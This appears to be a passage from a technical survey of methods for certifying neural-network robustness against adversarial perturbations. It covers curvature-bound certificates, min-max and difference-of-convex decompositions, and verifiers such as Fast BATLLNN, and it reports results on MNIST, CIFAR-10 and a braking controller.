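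Boxes have many more corners. In *Robust Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems Using Convex Restriction* (2020), the number of corners per time step is 2 to the power of the total number of state variables and uncertain quantities. Four state variables and two uncertain quantities give 64 corners, so small controllers can use boxes, but image classifiers cannot.

Controllers can also reduce the tangent error by repeatedly improving a plan and taking new tangents around each version, as in *A successive convexification approach for robust receding horizon control* (2023). Without outside disturbances, the tube shrinks to a single path and the error vanishes. New tangents at the same input would not help a certificate, because the attacker's ball has a fixed size.

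### Limiting how fast the gradient changes

The corner method suits the l1 norm. For l2, one can instead limit the curvature of the decision function, meaning the rate at which its gradient changes. Let m be the value of f at x, s the l2 length of its gradient there, and M a number such that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most M·t. At distance t from x, f can then fall at a rate of at most s + M·t. Adding this up over a distance r gives

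f(x + δ) ≥ m − s·r − M·r²/2 whenever ‖δ‖ = r.

The right-hand side reaches zero at

r = (−s + √(s² + 2·M·m)) / M.

For m = 1, s = 1 and M = 2, the certified radius is 0.62. For a convex f with the same value and slope, the tangent-plane radius is m/s = 1, which the formula approaches as M goes to zero. When s = 0, the formula gives a finite radius of √(2m/M), whereas m/s grows without bound as s approaches zero.

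This is the tangent bound with a particular choice of convex functions g and h. If f bends downwards at a rate of at most M, then g(z) = f(z) + (M/2)·‖z‖² is convex. Subtracting h(z) = (M/2)·‖z‖² gives back f, and replacing g with its tangent at x gives the inequality above. Because h curves equally in every direction, its effect on an l2 ball is known without checking any corners. The argument needs no limit on how sharply f bends upwards.

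The method does not cover ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at a crease, so no finite M exists. In the first example, the slope of f is zero until x = 0.1 and −10 immediately afterwards. Smoothing the crease does not help much. Replacing the ReLU in that example with a softplus that stays within 0.007 of it produces a curvature as high as 250. The formula then certifies a radius of 0.09, less than half the true 0.2.

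### Curvature certificates in tests

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced certificates based on provable curvature bounds. They use curvature limits in both directions and solve an optimisation problem instead of applying a formula. For a number η, they minimise

½·‖z − x‖² + η·f(z)

over all z. If η is small enough, the upward curve of the squared distance outweighs any downward bending of η·f(z), so the problem is convex. On the decision boundary f is zero, so the minimum cannot exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. They choose the η that gives the highest minimum. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example.

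They tested fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST, with 1,024 units per hidden layer. With a training penalty on the curvature bound, they found the provably closest adversarial example for 44.17% of test images in networks with one hidden layer, 22.59% with two and 19.53% with three. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The next table gives certified accuracy (%) at an l2 radius of 0.5. The last column shows the results when training on the worst-case inputs that the method finds is added. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 97% and 99% throughout.

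| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and worst-case inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17 | 83.53 | 95.59 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 88.33 | 94.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 89.61 | 93.41 |

The zeros are at least partly due to loose bounds. For the ordinary three-layer network, the average certified radius was 0.07 with the curvature method but 0.25 with CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds. The curvature bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, so it grows rapidly with depth unless training keeps it down.

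At the larger radius of 1.58, softplus networks with two, three and four layers trained this way reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19%, respectively. The best rival methods in the comparison, which train on interval or polytope bounds, stayed near 45%. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead find a quadratic function that provably lies below the decision function.

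In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab derive the closed formula for the radius, in any lp norm, and a better way to bound the curvature. Suppose one layer has Lipschitz constant K1 and curvature M1, and the next has K2 and M2. In the l2 norm, the curvature of the two together is at most

K2·M1 + M2·K1².

Applying this rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network. If no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1, the layers' curvatures add up instead of multiplying. The bound can also be specific to one input, because a certificate at x requires only a bound on how far the gradient elsewhere can differ from the gradient at x.

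In the example with m = 1 and s = 1, the curvature formula certifies a larger radius than a Lipschitz constant of 2 if M is below 4. The Lipschitz constant would certify a radius of 0.5.

Their CIFAR-10 results, again in per cent, compare Lipschitz-based training with training that penalises curvature. The radii are in l2.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
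|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Lipschitz | 58.57 | 36.25 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional | Curvature | 61.15 | 49.53 | 16.95 |
| Fully connected | Lipschitz | 60.63 | 42.73 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected | Curvature | 62.1 | 52.09 | 29.17 |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | No curvature penalty | 57.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | Curvature | 53.2 | 46.6 | 31.6 |

Penalising curvature raised certified accuracy in every pair, although it reduced ordinary accuracy for the network built from 1-Lipschitz layers. Newer Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt reach much higher certified accuracy than any of the six rows.

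A curvature bound can also prove that an attack exists. If f starts at m with slope s and its gradient changes slowly, walking straight downhill must reach zero within a distance of

(s − √(s² − 2·M·m)) / M,

provided that s² is at least 2·M·m. For m = 1, s = 1 and M = 0.4, the boundary lies between 0.85 and 1.38 from the input. Entesari and colleagues applied both formulas to a CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy. At radius 36/255, they certified 47.16% of the test images as correctly classified and robust, and proved that another 6.45% were correctly classified but not robust. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 49.74%, and no better verifier could raise it above that range.

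### Minimising one convex function at a time

Curvature bounds do not apply to ReLU networks, but one can certify these networks exactly if the decision function can be written as the minimum of a manageable number of convex functions. This minimum is positive on a ball exactly when every function is positive there, so one can minimise each function over the ball separately with an ordinary convex program.

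A difference of convex functions takes this form whenever h is the maximum of finitely many planes q1, …, qK. Subtracting the largest plane from g gives the smallest of the differences, so

f = the minimum of g − q1, …, g − qK.

Each g − qk is convex, so the tangent-plane certificate applies to it, and the smallest of the K radii is valid for f. In the first example, the planes 0 and 10x − 1 give an unlimited radius and a radius of 2/10 = 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.2, which is again exact. For l1 balls, this gives the same result as checking corners, but it works equally well in the l2 and l-infinity norms. Minimising each g − qk exactly can certify a larger radius. In the example where f never fell below 1 but the tangent certified only 0.2, the two minima are 1 and 1.5, so every radius is certified.

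The difficulty is that a convex network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can have up to about 19 trillion planes. A designer could limit each convex logit to, for example, 20 planes, so that certifying a prediction among ten classes would require at most 180 tangent-plane radii. This limit would probably reduce accuracy, and no published source seems to propose it.

Anderson and colleagues work with the min-max form of a one-output ReLU network,

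f(x) = minimum over i of [maximum over j of (a_ij·x + b_ij)].

In their convex program, each convex function i has its own attack x_i and weight λ_i. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the program minimises the weighted average of the functions' values. An average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so at the optimum only functions that reach the overall minimum have positive weight, and their x_i are worst-case attacks. The product λ_i·x_i is not convex, so the program uses y_i = λ_i·x_i as a variable in place of x_i. The term for function i then becomes the maximum over j of a_ij·y_i + b_ij·λ_i, which is jointly convex in y_i and λ_i.

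This provably works if the attack set is bounded and two mild technical conditions hold. However, minimising the functions one at a time takes smaller programs, which can run in parallel, and a verifier can stop as soon as one of them gives a negative value. Having few functions makes certification fast, however one organises the computation.

### A braking controller, two digits and a faster verifier

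Anderson and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car approaching a crossing while another car approaches from the side at constant speed. The controller receives the positions and speeds of both cars and outputs an acceleration. It is a minimum of ten functions, each the maximum of ten planes, trained to imitate 500 drives by a hand-written controller. They proved that the acceleration is negative, so the car brakes, in every state within a four-dimensional box. The box covers the cases where the other car is approaching or inside the crossing and the controlled car has not yet reached it. The guaranteed braking was stronger when the controlled car was faster or closer. The proof does not by itself ensure that the car stops in time.

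Their other test compared their classifier with a ReLU network verified by alpha-beta-CROWN, on the task of telling 3s from 8s. Their classifier had larger certified radii and was faster to check. The ReLU network had 100 hidden units, the fewest that reached comparable accuracy. They trained it against attacks of size up to 0.3, but trained their own network only against attacks of size up to 0.05. The experiment shows that a small min-max network can be both accurate and easy to verify on an easy task, but it did not involve converting an existing network.

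*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) verifies networks with the opposite arrangement, a maximum of minimums of planes. Proving that the output of such a network stays below a limit is easy. The output exceeds the limit only where all the planes in one of the minimums exceed it, and a few linear programs can check each minimum for such a point. A lower limit on the output is much harder to prove, and *Fast BATLLNN* does it by listing the regions into which the planes cut the input space. The number of regions grows roughly as Nⁿ for N planes and n inputs. This exponent is half that of the earlier algorithm in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020).

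On its developers' own test problems, the verifier was more than 400 times faster than its nearest competitor. It is fast because it accepts only one architecture, which limited it to one benchmark in the 2023 verification competition, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Rewriting a maximum of minimums as a minimum of maximums swaps the easy and hard directions, but the number of terms can grow exponentially. With 50 minimums of two planes each, direct expansion gives 2⁵⁰ terms. A network can therefore be easy to certify for one class and hard for the other, even when both forms exist in principle.

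It is an open question how many pieces a useful image classifier would need. The CIFAR-10 training cats and dogs are convexly separable, so a single convex function with one plane per sensitive image, 5,000 in all, can separate them. Anderson and colleagues cite a much looser general bound, that separating p points from q others takes at most p·q planes in min-max form, which would be 25 million here. Both figures are for fitting the training images, which is easier than classifying new images well, and neither shows how many planes that would take. Both Ferlez and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues leave the efficient conversion of trained deep networks to others.

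### Optimising over trained networks

Explicit difference-of-convex forms are also useful for optimising over a trained network. DCEmbed, a planning method by Sreekumar and colleagues, does this by taking repeated tangent steps. In one test, which resembles an attack on a classifier, it divides a limited budget of chemical changes among 800 water samples to maximise the number that a trained network labels drinkable.

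Each method's score measures how far its best solution so far was from the best known one, averaged over the time limit. A score of 100% means no improvement on the starting point. DCEmbed scored 22.6%, while the better of two exact methods scored 97.4%. That exact method needed about 89,000 binary variables for the network's ReLU units, and DCEmbed needs none.

The method gives no certificates, and Sreekumar and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of convergence or optimality. The earlier *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Liu and Dvorkin, 2025) uses a different decomposition, with a penalty for violating the ReLU equations, and then applies the same kind of repeated tangent step.

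*Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation* (Peiris and Sukhorukova, 2026) uses the decomposition to train networks. It writes functions of the weights as differences of convex functions, which implies nothing about what happens when the input changes. On a small set of heart recordings with labels of 0 and 1, the method fitted every label exactly with two hidden units, while a standard training algorithm had a largest error of about 0.5. The method took up to 30 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the standard algorithm, and it usually ran out of time on a larger set of recordings.

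For lower bounds, researchers mostly rely on relaxations that do not use this decomposition. For example, *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) obtained bounds that matched the exact answer in 95% of cases on small ReLU networks.

Still, DCEmbed's formulas would make the tangent-and-corner bound easy to compute for any trained ReLU network. Sreekumar and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, both convex parts are weighted sums of the network's hidden activations, with nonnegative weights that one can compute once and store. Evaluating h at the corners of an l1 ball in d dimensions therefore takes 2d ordinary forward passes. For the earlier tent-shaped network with a threshold of 0.5, the parts are g = max(1, |x|) − 0.5 and h = |x|. At x = 0.2, g is flat, so the bound is 0.5 − |z|. It reaches zero at z = 0.5, which is 0.3 away, so it certifies the exact radius.

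A deep network is unlikely to do as well. The stored weights multiply the absolute values of the network's weights from layer to layer, so g will usually bend far more than f, and the tangent to g will fall far below g. Nobody appears to have measured how small the certified radii would be on a trained image classifier.
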